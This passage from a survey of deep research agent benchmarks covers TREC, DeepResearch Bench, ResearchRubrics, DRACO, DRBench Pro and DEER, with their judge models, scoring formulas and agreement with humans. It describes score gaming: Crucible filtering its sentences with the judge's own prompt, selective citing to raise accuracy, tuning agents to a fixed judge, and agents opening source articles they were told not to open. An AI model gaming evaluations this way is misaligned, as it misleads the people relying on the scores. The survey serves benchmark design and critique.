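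The team then compared one of these near-perfect reports with an ordinary Crucible report on the same request, about lawsuits against Bayer. They couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts. This was an informal comparison of a single pair by the people who built the system, but a report with a near-perfect score should have been clearly better.

Receiving the gold nuggets is the worst case, since systems in a real evaluation have to guess them. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) shows that automatically generated nuggets can rank systems fairly similarly to human ones, with a τ of 0.734 between the two rankings of RAGTIME systems. But two sets of nuggets can produce similar rankings without containing the same facts. In RAGTIME, Crucible's best nugget coverage was 0.35, against a median of 0.33 for all participants, so its guesses gave it little advantage. The risk may be greater in the RAG track,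 where language models propose the nuggets before people edit them and a system can use the same models.

### What happened at TREC 2025

Leaked prompts affected scores in practice. RAGTIME used Auto-ARGUE to grade citations, and Crucible filtered its sentences with Auto-ARGUE's prompt. Dietz and colleagues report that filtering raised Crucible's citation support from 0.83 to 0.99. In the RAG track, where people graded the citations, Crucible's filtered runs had a weighted precision of only 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the method.

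The human figures don't show what filtering achieved, because the assessors graded none of Crucible's unfiltered runs. They are still informative, because they differ between methods that Auto-ARGUE couldn't tell apart. Dietz, Li and colleagues, in *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*, give the RAGTIME scores by method. The table sets these beside the final scores in the RAG track, where gpt-oss-120B also graded the citations:

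| How Crucible chose its sentences | RAGTIME, Auto-ARGUE | RAG track, people | RAG track, gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a question and its expected answer, citation filter | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| The same, with an added nugget filter | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| From the question alone, both filters | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Human assessors rated the third method's citations best. The team suspects that supplying the expected answer encourages the model to write sentences that the document doesn't support. A developer who saw only the Auto-ARGUE scores would have had no reason to prefer the third method. But gpt-oss-120B, whose prompt Crucible had not used, ranked the three methods in the same order as the assessors did, although its scores were too high. The comparison is inexact because the two tracks had different requests and documents.

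### Keeping the judge independent

Dietz and colleagues suggest grading with models and prompts that developers haven't built into their systems, and the agreement between gpt-oss-120B and the assessors supports this remedy. They also suggest keeping the gold nuggets secret and letting developers submit systems to a platform that returns only scores. They don't recommend avoiding the judge's methods altogether. One member of the team found the citations in the filtered Bayer report more faithful, and the team recommends citation filtering for future systems. The filter may improve reports, but scores produced with the same prompt as the filter can't show by how much.

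As with private BrowseComp questions, outsiders can't check secret nuggets for errors, and the nuggets don't stay secret once organisers publish the data for reuse. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines secrecy with a steady supply of new requests. Developers submit judge programs, which grade answers from current TREC tracks before anyone releases the human grades. The 2026 Auto-Judge track builds on this design.

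The first tests show why language model judges need to be checked against human grades on each kind of task. Farzi and colleagues had two language models rate how relevant each answer was to its request, without using nuggets. On the RAG track, the models' rankings had a τ of 0.49 and 0.51 with the official content ranking, compared with 0.26 for a simple formula based on word matches and answer length. On DRAGUN, the formula did better than both models, with 0.53 against 0.40 and 0.43.

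## DeepResearch Bench: a judge model compares reports with a reference report

Answers in the TREC RAG track had at most 400 words, while a deep research agent's report can be dozens of pages long. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimate that an expert needs 30 to 60 minutes to review one such report thoroughly. They therefore use a judge model to score each report side by side with a reference report on the same task. A separate procedure checks the citations.

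*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse et al., 2025), from FutureSearch, is a different benchmark with almost the same name. It gives agents stored web pages and, according to Epoch AI, grades them with precision, recall, F1 or a simple right-or-wrong score, depending on the task.

### The tasks

To choose topics, Du and colleagues started with 96,147 queries that people had sent to a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out the 44,019 that called for several rounds of searching and a report, then sorted them into 22 fields, such as finance, history and transport. The benchmark has 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, spread across the fields in roughly the same proportions as those queries.

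People with a PhD or more than five years' experience in a field wrote the tasks to test the limits of what agents can do, so although the topics are typical of what users ask about, the difficulty may not be. The benchmark also averages fewer than five tasks per field, which is too few to show reliably which agent is best in a particular field.

### How RACE scores a report

The report score is called RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation). It takes five steps:

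1. The judge model reads the task and sets weights for four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and the scoring program averages the weights.
2. The judge writes specific criteria for the task within each dimension, with weights that add up to 1.
3. A cleaning step removes citation formatting from the report, because long or complicated citations can distort the judge's scores.
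4. The judge reads the report and the reference together and scores both on every criterion.
5. The program combines the scores for each document into a weighted total, then divides the report's total by the sum of both totals.

Suppose the judge scores out of 10 and produces these weights and dimension scores:

| Dimension | Weight | Report | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 7 | 9 |
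| Insight | 0.4 | 7 | 8 |
| Instruction-following | 0.2 | 8 | 7 |
| Readability | 0.1 | 7 | 7 |
| Weighted total | | 7.2 | 8.0 |

$$\mathrm{RACE}=\frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}}+S_{\text{reference}}}=\frac{7.2}{7.2+8.0}=0.474$$

A score of 0.5 means that the judge rated the report as highly as the reference. If the report's total were 9.0, its RACE score would be 0.529. Leaderboards multiply the score by 100, so in this example a 25% increase in the judge's rating appears as a rise from 47.4 to 52.9. A perfect total of 10 would raise the score only to 55.6.

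Dividing a score by its distance from 100 undoes this compression. A score of 40 means the report earned about 67% of the reference's total (40/60), and a score of 45 means about 82% (45/55). Du and colleagues liken scores of 45 and 50 to human grades of 90 and 100, which makes the gap sound smaller than their formula implies.

DeepResearch Bench uses a reference report because judge models tended to give uniformly high scores when they scored each report on its own. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research wrote the reference reports in April 2025. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mistakenly calls them expert reports, which could lead a reader to think that a score above 50 means an agent writes better than a human expert.

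RACE also doesn't test whether a report is true. The judge doesn't look anything up, and it reads the report with the citation formatting removed. An invented but plausible explanation could therefore raise the insight score.

### How FACT checks citations

To compute the citation score, FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness), a language model first extracts each claim from the report along with the link cited for it. If several claims repeat the same fact from the same page, the model keeps one. A program then downloads each page, and the model decides whether the page supports the claim. In a check of 100 pairs of claims and pages, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the original judge for this step, agreed with people on 96% of the supported claims and 92% of the unsupported ones.

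FACT produces two numbers. Citation accuracy is the share of claim-link pairs in which the linked page supports the claim, calculated for each report and then averaged. A report without citations gets zero. "Effective citations" is the average number of supported pairs per report.

Agents can rank differently on the two numbers because a long report can contain many good citations and many bad ones. In the 2025 tests, Gemini's agent had 111 supported citations per report with an accuracy of 81%, so its average report also had roughly 25 unsupported ones. Perplexity's agent had 31 supported citations per report with an accuracy of 90%, which leaves about three unsupported ones. Someone collecting sources to read might prefer Gemini's agent, while someone who can't check every link might prefer Perplexity's.

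Neither number covers claims without a citation, so an agent could raise its citation accuracy by citing sources only for the claims they most clearly support. The TREC RAG track's weighted recall penalises this, because it counts uncited sentences as unsupported. A cited page can also be wrong, so a claim it supports may still be false.

### The 2025 scores

Du and colleagues collected reports from four deep research agents in April and May 2025. The table also includes the scores that a newer judge, GPT-5.5, gave the same agents in 2026. The third column is an approximate conversion of the original RACE score.

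| Agent | RACE, original judge | Share of the reference's total | RACE, GPT-5.5 | Citation accuracy | Supported citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 96% | 50.0 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 89% | 47.8 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 73% | 43.1 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 67% | 41.2 | 83.6% | 8.2 |

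Gemini's score near 50 is expected, since the reference reports came from the same product in the same month. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an ordinary model with a search tool, scored 40.7, slightly above Grok's dedicated research agent.

### Agreement with experts

To test RACE, Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 people with master's degrees and relevant knowledge. Three of them scored each of the four agents' reports on the 50 Chinese tasks, 200 reports in all. Four reports on one task form six pairs, so there were 300 pairs to compare. The table shows how often each method preferred the same report as the experts:

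| Method | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| RACE | 71.3% |
| RACE without weights | 71.1% |
| RACE with report and reference in reverse order | 69.6% |
| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.3% |
| RACE without a reference | 66.6% |
| A simple prompt asking for a score | 58.9% |
| Experts with each other | 68.4% |

A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, because each expert has individual preferences and a judge close to the average view lacks most of these. This doesn't make it a better judge of research than an expert. With 300 pairs, each agreement rate has a margin of error of about five points, so RACE and the experts are roughly level. The clearest result is that the full method beats a simple prompt, though the elaborate weights seem to add almost nothing.

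It's not entirely clear what the 71.3% agreement rate measures. The paper defines agreement against the average of three experts, which is easier to match than one expert's opinion. But several of the published rates, including 58.89%, can't come from a whole number of pairs out of 300. They can come from 900 comparisons (300 pairs times three experts), so the team may have compared the judge with each expert separately, which would be the fairer test.

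Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.995 between RACE's and the experts' average scores for the agents. But the study compared only four agents, two of which were much better than the others, and even the simple prompt reached 0.989. This is good evidence that RACE can tell a strong agent from a weak one, but much weaker evidence that it can rank agents of similar quality. The study included no English reports, and all four agents averaged below 50, whereas today's leading agents score above that.

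### A new judge and the 2026 leaderboard

Google announced that it would retire Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2026, so the benchmark needed another judge. The project's code page, *DeepResearch Bench*, compares three candidates on the same 200 reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on 73.0% of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 71.0%. By the project's updated calculation, the experts agreed with each other 68.8% of the time. The new models are far more capable than those of early 2025 but agree with the experts about as often, probably because the experts' own disagreement limits the agreement rate.

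GPT-5.5 became the official judge in May, although its correlation with the experts on the agents' average scores was only 0.897, below the 0.95 needed for statistical significance with four agents. The drop is hard to explain, because GPT-5.5 ranked the four agents in the same order over all 100 tasks, with nearly the same gaps as before.

The leaderboard of 14 September 2026 appears in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) from the Chinese company Meituan. Meituan's team also tested its own agent and three current products with the same judge:

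| System | RACE | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch | 55.99 | Official leaderboard |
| cellcog-max | 55.78 | Official leaderboard |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 55.25 | Meituan's test |
| SPIA DeepResearch | 55.12 | Official leaderboard |
| ChatGPT Deep Research, GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.95 | Meituan's test |
| Claude Deep Research, Opus 5 | 53.43 | Meituan's test |
| Gemini Deep Research, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.21 | Meituan's test |

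The leading system's reports scored about 127% of the reference reports' total. It leads second place by about 1% of that total, or less than a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale. Meituan's averages also leave out missing reports, and the number of scored reports varied between systems.

As on BrowseComp-Plus, the harness greatly affects the score. Meituan's previous model scored 47.65 when it searched in a simple loop and then wrote the report. The same model scored 53.58 in a harness where several agents planned the report, researched its sections separately and edited the result. Switching to a newer model added another 1.67 points.

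Comparing scores across research papers requires particular care because the papers don't all use the same judge model. *Dr.Credit* (2026), for example, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, and *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Does the judge favour its own model family?

A Gemini model originally compared every report with a Gemini reference, and a Gemini agent came first, so the scores may have been biased towards Gemini. Replacing the judge with an OpenAI model partly tests this. If judges favoured their own family, OpenAI's agent should have gained on Gemini's, but Gemini's lead grew slightly, from 1.9 to 2.1 points.

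This makes strong self-preference by the judge an unlikely explanation for Gemini's lead, but the reference stayed the same and could still contribute to it. The judge writes its criteria from the task and not from the reference, which limits the reference's influence. But it reads each report alongside the reference and may score a report higher for covering the same points. Du and colleagues could test this by repeating the evaluation with another agent's reports as references, which their comparison of RACE variants doesn't include.

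The newer products haven't had the same check. ChatGPT's agent leads Claude's by 1.5 points under a judge from OpenAI, and a second judge from another company would help show whether that lead is real.

### Does a longer report score higher?

The number of supported citations rises with report length almost by definition, so Meituan's team recommends publishing both. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether length raises the RACE score.

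Meituan's results give some reason to worry that the judge rewards padding. The team acknowledges that its system favours coverage and can produce long, dense or repetitive reports. Of the four systems the team tested, its own scored highest on comprehensiveness (56.2) and second-lowest on readability (50.0), yet it came first overall. This isn't proof, since the additional material may be useful. A proper test would be to add repetition to a report without adding information and check whether the score rises.

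Another remedy is to specify the report's length in the task. FINDER, the benchmark in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, rewrites the DeepResearch Bench prompts with instructions on length and format, according to the summary *FINDER and DEFT*.

### Tuning to the benchmark

The organisers publish the tasks, criteria and scoring code, and require the full reports with each submission, which makes the results easier to check. But developers can also score their own agents repeatedly before submitting, and with only 100 fixed tasks, they can gradually adapt an agent to the judge's preferences.

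An agent can also imitate the scoring method. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built DuMate-DeepResearch, which writes quality criteria for each task and uses them to guide its writing and decide when to stop. This resembles the judge's second step, and TREC showed how much a score can rise when a system uses its judge's methods. DuMate scored 58.0 on DeepResearch Bench and 62.0 on the benchmark's successor. The successor's criteria come from expert articles that the agent isn't allowed to use, so imitating RACE probably doesn't explain all of DuMate's success.

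### DeepResearch Bench II

Several members of the original team built a successor, *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), that drops both the reference report and the criteria written by the judge. They argue that a judge can't verify a criterion such as "gave reasons for labor loss", because any plausible reason would satisfy it. Their criteria contain the answer; for example, one requires the report to state that small cities lose workers because the available jobs don't match the workers' skills.

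The benchmark has 132 tasks, each based on a published review article or institutional report. A language model drafted each task and its criteria from the source, then tested the criteria on that source. If the source met fewer than 90% of the criteria for information or analysis, the model started again. Experts spent more than 400 hours revising the drafts. The 9,430 criteria, about 71 per task, cover information recall, analysis and presentation. A report's score is essentially the share of criteria it meets.

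In a test on ten reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 91.8% of these yes-or-no decisions. This figure isn't comparable to the 71% agreement for RACE, because checking whether a report contains a stated fact is easier than choosing the better of two long reports.

At launch, OpenAI's agent led with 45.4%, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro agent at 44.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro agent at 42.0%. It stayed ahead of both when GPT-5.5 regraded the text of the reports. A bias towards Gemini's style in the first benchmark's reference reports could explain the reversal from that benchmark, but so could the differences in tasks and grading method.

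Meituan's team tested the same systems on both benchmarks with GPT-5.5 as the judge:

| System | First benchmark, RACE | Second benchmark, overall | Information recall | Analysis | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 55.3 | 51.4% | 46.4% | 60.7% | 83.1% |
| ChatGPT | 55.0 | 47.2% | 42.0% | 52.3% | 87.0% |
| Claude | 53.4 | 48.2% | 44.4% | 51.2% | 81.0% |
| Gemini | 50.2 | 46.7% | 41.8% | 51.3% | 84.8% |

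All four systems met more than 80% of the presentation criteria but fewer than half of the information criteria. A well-organised report can therefore omit most of the facts that an expert included. For instance, LongCat's report on portfolio management had a detailed plan with 19 subsections but missed required material on CPPI, a strategy for limiting investment losses.

Li and colleagues interpret the low scores as a large gap between agents and human experts. The scores don't measure that gap directly, because the source article passes most of the criteria by design. Another expert answering the same question would choose some different facts and lose marks too. An agent gets no credit for a correct and important finding that the article left out, and it loses no marks for a false claim unless the claim causes the report to fail a criterion. *RubricAtlas* (2026) tested different ways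 of selecting reference reports, and its results favour combining requirements from several experts' reports over relying on one.

The source articles are also on the web. Li and colleagues told agents not to open them, but some did anyway. If a sentence meets a criterion by citing a source article, the judge gives it −1 instead of credit. An agent can still avoid the penalty by reading the article and citing another page, so Li and colleagues recommend that developers block the articles in the search tool.

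## ResearchRubrics and DRBench Pro: reports graded against expert checklists

If a judge model gives a report 7 out of 10 for insight, a reader can't tell what it needed to get an 8. Checklist benchmarks replace these ratings with many narrow decisions, such as whether a report on social media covers at least five areas of society. People can check each decision, and the failed criteria show what the report lacked. DeepResearch Bench II takes its criteria from published articles, but people can also write criteria for each request without a reference text.

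### Writing the criteria

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took this approach for 101 research requests on subjects such as business planning, history and consumer advice. The team, most of whom worked at the data company Scale AI, spent more than 2,800 hours producing 2,593 criteria, or about 65 minutes per criterion. One person drafted each request and its criteria, a second worked with the first to improve them, and a third made the final changes. No language model wrote any criteria.

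The paper calls these writers experts, meaning that they have a strong science or engineering background and are skilled at designing tasks. They chose subjects they were familiar with, but weren't necessarily specialists in them.

The criteria are of six kinds:

| Kind | Share of criteria | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit requirements | 39.4% | Points an informed reader would expect without asking, such as a treatment's side effects |
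| Explicit requirements | 27.7% | Points the request asks for |
| Synthesis | 15.8% | Whether the report connects its sources or only lists facts |
| Communication | 7.8% | Clarity, organisation and tone |
| Instruction following | 5.8% | Required formats and exclusions |
| References | 3.5% | Whether citations are specific, relevant and support the claims |

Criteria about references average fewer than one per request, so a report with poor citations may lose very little.

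### From verdicts to a score

Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Positive weights reward content the report should have, and negative weights penalise faults. A weight of 4 or 5 in either direction makes the criterion mandatory. A judge model decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully, partly or not at all, which gives $m_i$ a value of 1, 0.5 or 0. For a negative criterion, "satisfied" means that the report has the fault. The score is

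$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

One request is to assess whether social media has done society more good or more harm. The first three criteria below come from the paper, and the last two are hypothetical. In two-level grading, "partly" counts as "no".

| Criterion | Weight | Satisfied? | Points, three levels | Points, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies at least five areas of society | +5 | Fully | 5 | 5 |
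| Discusses laws or regulation in at least one area | +3 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Makes blanket claims about mental health without citations | −4 | Partly | −2 | 0 |
| Weighs good and bad effects in every area | +5 | Partly | 2.5 | 0 |
| Explains how the areas lead to the overall verdict | +3 | Fully | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | | | 8.5 | 8 |

The positive weights total 16, so the report scores 8.5/16, or 0.53, with three levels and 8/16, or 0.50, with two. Two-level grading is stricter about desirable content but more lenient about faults. On the paper's three criteria alone, the score is 0.625 with two levels and 0.375 with three. EvalScope's *ResearchRubrics*, a guide to running the benchmark with an open-source testing tool, uses two levels and warns that its scores aren't comparable with the paper's three-level scores.

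A report can fail a mandatory criterion and still score well. The paper calls such a response fundamentally flawed, but if a checklist has 25 positive criteria with an average weight of 3, missing one with a weight of 5 lowers the score by less than 7 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 60% could reflect either dangerous gaps or just a lack of polish. Publishing the share of mandatory criteria met would help separate the two cases.

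Scale AI's *rubrics as rewards*, which concerns training models, found that having a judge form one overall score from a checklist worked consistently better than combining separate verdicts with a formula. The same may be true for grading reports, but a single score doesn't show which criteria a report failed, so it is less useful for diagnosing an agent's mistakes.

### Results for three products

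These are the scores of three deep research agents from 2025, with the average length of their reports:

| Agent | Score, three levels | Score, two levels | Words per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% | 7,519 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% | 6,270 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% | 1,829 |

With 101 requests, Gemini's lead over OpenAI could easily be due to chance. Implicit requirements made up 45% to 49% of the failed criteria in an average task, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that agents struggle to infer what users leave unsaid. They may be right, but implicit requirements are also 39% of all criteria, so they would make up a large share of the failures even if agents handled them as well as the rest.

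Scores were also 3 to 6 points lower, depending on the agent, on requests with at least four reasoning steps than on those with one. The paper describes these drops as sharp, but they are fairly small.

The agents rank in the same order by score as by report length. In the 2025 version of the paper, Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports by the same agent also tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3 for Gemini and OpenAI. A longer report has more room to cover the criteria, but the judge may also favour length itself. They recommend testing this by varying the length while keeping the information constant.

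*RubricAtlas*, which grades financial reports against a checklist, includes an experiment of this kind. The researchers added 40% irrelevant text to 30 reports, or duplicated paragraphs, and found no detectable rise in the score. When they deleted the passages that answered one question, the score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21. This suggests that checklist scores depend much more on content than on length. However, the test could only rule out gains above about 3 points, and it didn't include wordy but relevant text, the padding an agent is more likely to write.

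### Agreement on single criteria

To check the judges, nine people graded all 303 reports in ResearchRubrics by hand. Sharma and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with theirs using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison on 3,695 decisions from 12 reports. Its criteria are based on whether a report covers particular facts from Wikipedia.

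| Benchmark | Judge | Macro-F1, two levels | Macro-F1, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |
| ResearchRubrics | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
| ResearchRubrics | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |
| DRBench Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| DRBench Pro | Qwen3.8 Max | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| DRBench Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.87 | 0.63 |

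Agreement was lower for every judge with three levels than with two. Part of the drop is expected, because random guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three. But the judges in ResearchRubrics also did worse relative to guessing, probably because "partly satisfied" has no clear boundary.

Agreement is probably higher in DRBench Pro because its criteria are narrow and factual. In ResearchRubrics, judges disagreed with people somewhat more often about synthesis and references than about most other kinds of criteria. As at TREC, grading errors affect an agent's average score less than they affect single verdicts, so anyone using the verdicts to correct a particular report should double-check them.

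The wording of the criteria also affects agreement. Adding a few examples, such as the names of relevant laws, raised two-level agreement by 1 to 3 points. When a language model expanded the criteria to about 100 words each, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Sharma and colleagues conclude that automated expansion can't replace expert writing. However, they had told the model to add missing information, so agreement may have fallen because the expanded criteria required more than the originals. In DRBench Pro, a language model wrote all the criteria and agreement was higher, but that doesn't show that they are the right criteria for judging a report.

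### DRACO and requests from real users

Perplexity built its own checklist benchmark, *DRACO* (2026), from requests to its deep research product. Its researchers sampled 1,000 difficult requests from September and October 2025, judging difficulty by signs of user dissatisfaction. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific, and the team selected 100. The topics therefore come from real users, but the rewriting supplied the wording and much of the detail. For example, one user's rough notes about industrial automation became a four-part assignment on Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, with a list of preferred sources.

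Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the 3,934 criteria with help from a language model. Each task has about 39, and roughly half of all the criteria check specific facts. The scoring formula is like the one in ResearchRubrics, but verdicts have two levels and totals are limited to between 0 and 100%. The penalties can be much larger. A dangerous medical recommendation can subtract 500 points, while no positive criterion is worth more than 20, so one such error can reduce a medical report's score to zero.

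The same reports got very different scores from different judges:

| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's agent with Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 75.5% | 50.4% |
| Perplexity's agent with Opus 4.5 | 67.2% | 70.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8% | 70.1% | 42.7% |
| Google's Gemini agent | 59.0% | 61.4% | 37.8% |
| OpenAI's agent with o3 | 52.1% | 49.4% | 31.7% |
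| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7% | 58.7% | 31.9% |
| OpenAI's agent with o4-mini | 41.9% | 41.7% | 25.3% |

The top four systems kept their order under all three judges. The paper calls the whole ranking stable, but Opus 4.5 scored 5 points below OpenAI's o3 agent under one judge and 9 points above it under another. A DRACO score therefore means little unless readers know which judge gave it.

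As with WANDR, Perplexity has an interest in the result, since it built the benchmark and its product ranked first. Some design choices worked against Perplexity. The tasks came from requests that had left its users dissatisfied, and the team sent about 45% of the tasks back for revision because Perplexity's agent scored above 90% on them. But the tasks also reflect what people ask Perplexity, and the researchers rewrote them to include the kinds of detail that accompany successful results on its product.

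Perplexity's best agent averaged 90.3% on the presentation criteria but only 67.9% on factual accuracy and 64.6% on citations. As in DeepResearch Bench II, a well-presented report can lack much of the required content. OpenAI's o3 agent didn't score high despite writing nearly three times as much text as Perplexity's best agent.

### DRBench Pro: breadth and depth

DRBench Pro measures how much of a subject a report covers. Huang and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and Tencent, chose 48 Wikipedia articles in 24 fields and followed their links for up to three steps. Claude Opus 4.8 selected the links, grouped them into 144 research tasks, and wrote a request for each task and a criterion for each link. There are 44,102 criteria, about 306 per task. Agents see only the request, which deliberately doesn't list the facts they are expected to find.

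The links form a tree with ten main branches per task. For a report on the British television executive Lew Grade, a branch might lead to the company ITC, then to its series *Thunderbirds*, and then to the series' co-creator, Gerry Anderson. Breadth weights the ten branches equally. Depth gives the most weight to the branches the report develops best, and reduces the credit for later facts in a chain if the report omits an earlier one. The overall score is the geometric mean of breadth and depth, $\sqrt{BD}$, which penalises imbalance. For example, a breadth of 30% and a depth of 60% give 42%, slightly below their ordinary average of 45%.

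The paper tests 16 agents with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. These are the leading agents, all three dedicated research products, and Qwen3.8 Max in two setups:

| Agent | Searches | Overall | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Live web | 57.04% | 53.09% | 61.91% |
| Grok 4.5 | Live web | 50.98% | 49.06% | 53.69% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | Live web | 49.45% | 45.77% | 54.32% |
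| Qwen3.8 Max | Wikipedia snapshot | 47.94% | 46.62% | 50.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Live web | 47.80% | 43.13% | 53.96% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Live web | 46.06% | 40.00% | 54.08% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Live web | 36.53% | 31.08% | 44.09% |
| Qwen Deep Research | Live web | 35.16% | 29.33% | 43.37% |

Dedicated research products had no general advantage over ordinary models with a search tool. All 16 agents scored higher on depth than on breadth, probably because the depth formula favours each report's best branches. Each measure is therefore better for comparing agents than for deciding whether an agent is weaker in breadth or depth.

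Seven models searched a frozen July 2026 copy of English Wikipedia instead of the live web. They used the same tools and budget, which makes comparisons among them fairer. But the criteria also come from Wikipedia, so these models searched only the site that contains the expected facts. This could explain much of the 11-point gap between the two Qwen3.8 Max setups, although the setups also followed different research procedures. Scores from the frozen copy and the live web shouldn't be ranked together.

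Claude Opus 5 may also have benefited because another Claude model built the benchmark. Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten tasks with Kimi K2.6, a model from another company. Opus 5 still came first among the four models tested, but its lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. All four scores fell by at least 12 points, so they depend heavily on which model chose the facts.

The breadth and depth formulas seem to capture something readers value. Three experts rated 72 reports, and their overall ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with DRBench Pro's score, compared with 0.60 for the plain share of criteria met. But a Wikipedia link isn't necessarily important to the person asking, and a focused report can lose marks for leaving out material its reader doesn't need.

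### How the choice of expert changes the result

A report graded against a checklist gets credit only for points the checklist's author thought of. To measure how much this matters, *RubricAtlas* groups 3,079 Chinese financial reports from 64 institutions into 99 types and uses language models to extract the questions that reports of each type tend to answer, such as what gives a company an advantage over its competitors. The typical expert report covers only 54% of the questions for its type.

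They then regraded ten agents, using only the questions answered in the expert report each task came from. The average score rose by 10.5 points, and the rank correlation with the full checklist was 0.60, so about 9 of the 45 pairs of agents changed order. With the same number of questions chosen at random, the correlation was 0.81, or about 4 pairs. Using fewer questions therefore explains only part of the change in order. Scores probably rose partly because each task hinted at the analyses in its source report, and partly because those reports contained more of the common questions, which agents answered better.

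In *RubricAtlas*, questions from three reports covered 79% of the full list, and questions from ten covered 96%. DeepResearch Bench II uses a single source article for each task, so this finding is a reason to treat small differences there with caution. ResearchRubrics may have a similar problem, since one person proposed each checklist, although two others reviewed it. The RubricAtlas experiment covered only Chinese financial research, and other fields may need more or fewer reports.

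### Coverage and truth

A report that passes a checklist contains most of the content the checklist's writer expected. This is useful evidence about coverage, especially when the criteria come from several experts. Failed criteria are also informative, but they don't show whether the agent missed the material or found it and left it out.

A high score is much weaker evidence that the report is true, because the judge in ResearchRubrics, like the one in RACE, doesn't look anything up. For example, one criterion asks for a law or regulation on social media. A report that named a real law but described it wrongly could pass unless the judge recognised the error.

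Some criteria do test facts. EvalScope shows a 4-point penalty for including events from another year in a plan for the Fourth of July 2025 in Washington. DRACO's factual criteria go further by stating what a correct report should contain. But a checklist can only test the facts and errors its writers foresee, and twenty factual criteria leave most claims in a long report unchecked.

Asking a judge model to look for errors in general doesn't solve this. *RubricAtlas* had two judges check the same reports for ten kinds of flaw, such as wrong calculations and missing qualifications. Their typical agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.16, compared with 0.71 on whether the required content was present. For missing qualifications, one judge flagged 341 answers and the other 25, with only 8 in common. Checking individual claims against sources, as the DEER and DREAM benchmarks do, gives a judge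 a more definite task.

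## DEER and DREAM: checking a report's claims and sources

A claim can have a citation that supports it and still be false. In 2025, Microsoft's assistant Copilot said in answer to a question that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden hadn't joined. According to the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, Copilot accurately cited a 2023 story by the Canadian broadcaster CBC. But Sweden had joined in 2024, and NATO had 32 members.

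Checking a claim therefore means checking whether it has a citation, whether the cited page supports it, and whether it is true. Copilot's claim would have passed FACT, the citation score in DeepResearch Bench, and a TREC assessor who compared the claim only with the cited page would also have accepted it.

### How DEER traces claims to sources

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, wrote 50 report tasks in 13 fields by turning questions from Humanity's Last Exam into requests for expert reports. To check a report's sources, GPT-5-mini splits it into single claims and sorts them into six types:

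| Type | Where the evidence is | Does DEER check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The claim has its own citation | Yes |
| B | A source cited elsewhere in the same section | Yes |
| C | A source cited in an earlier section | Yes |
| D | None needed, because the claim summarises the report itself | No |
| E | None needed, for example because it is common knowledge | No |
| F | The claim needs a source but has none | No |

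In one example, a report cites a web page for the claim that solar cells have passed 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence, which has no citation, attributes the gain to layers of different materials. DEER traces this sentence to the one before it and checks it against the same page. A later claim, that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, can't be traced to any source, so it is type F.

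Only 62.5% of the checkable claims in the reports had their own citation. Han, Kim and colleagues estimate that tracing uncited claims to their sources raises the share DEER can check to about 91%. Tracing is fairer than TREC's scoring to a paragraph that cites its source only once, at the start. But in a test on 131 uncited claims, its precision was 0.71, and a claim traced to the wrong page will probably fail the check.

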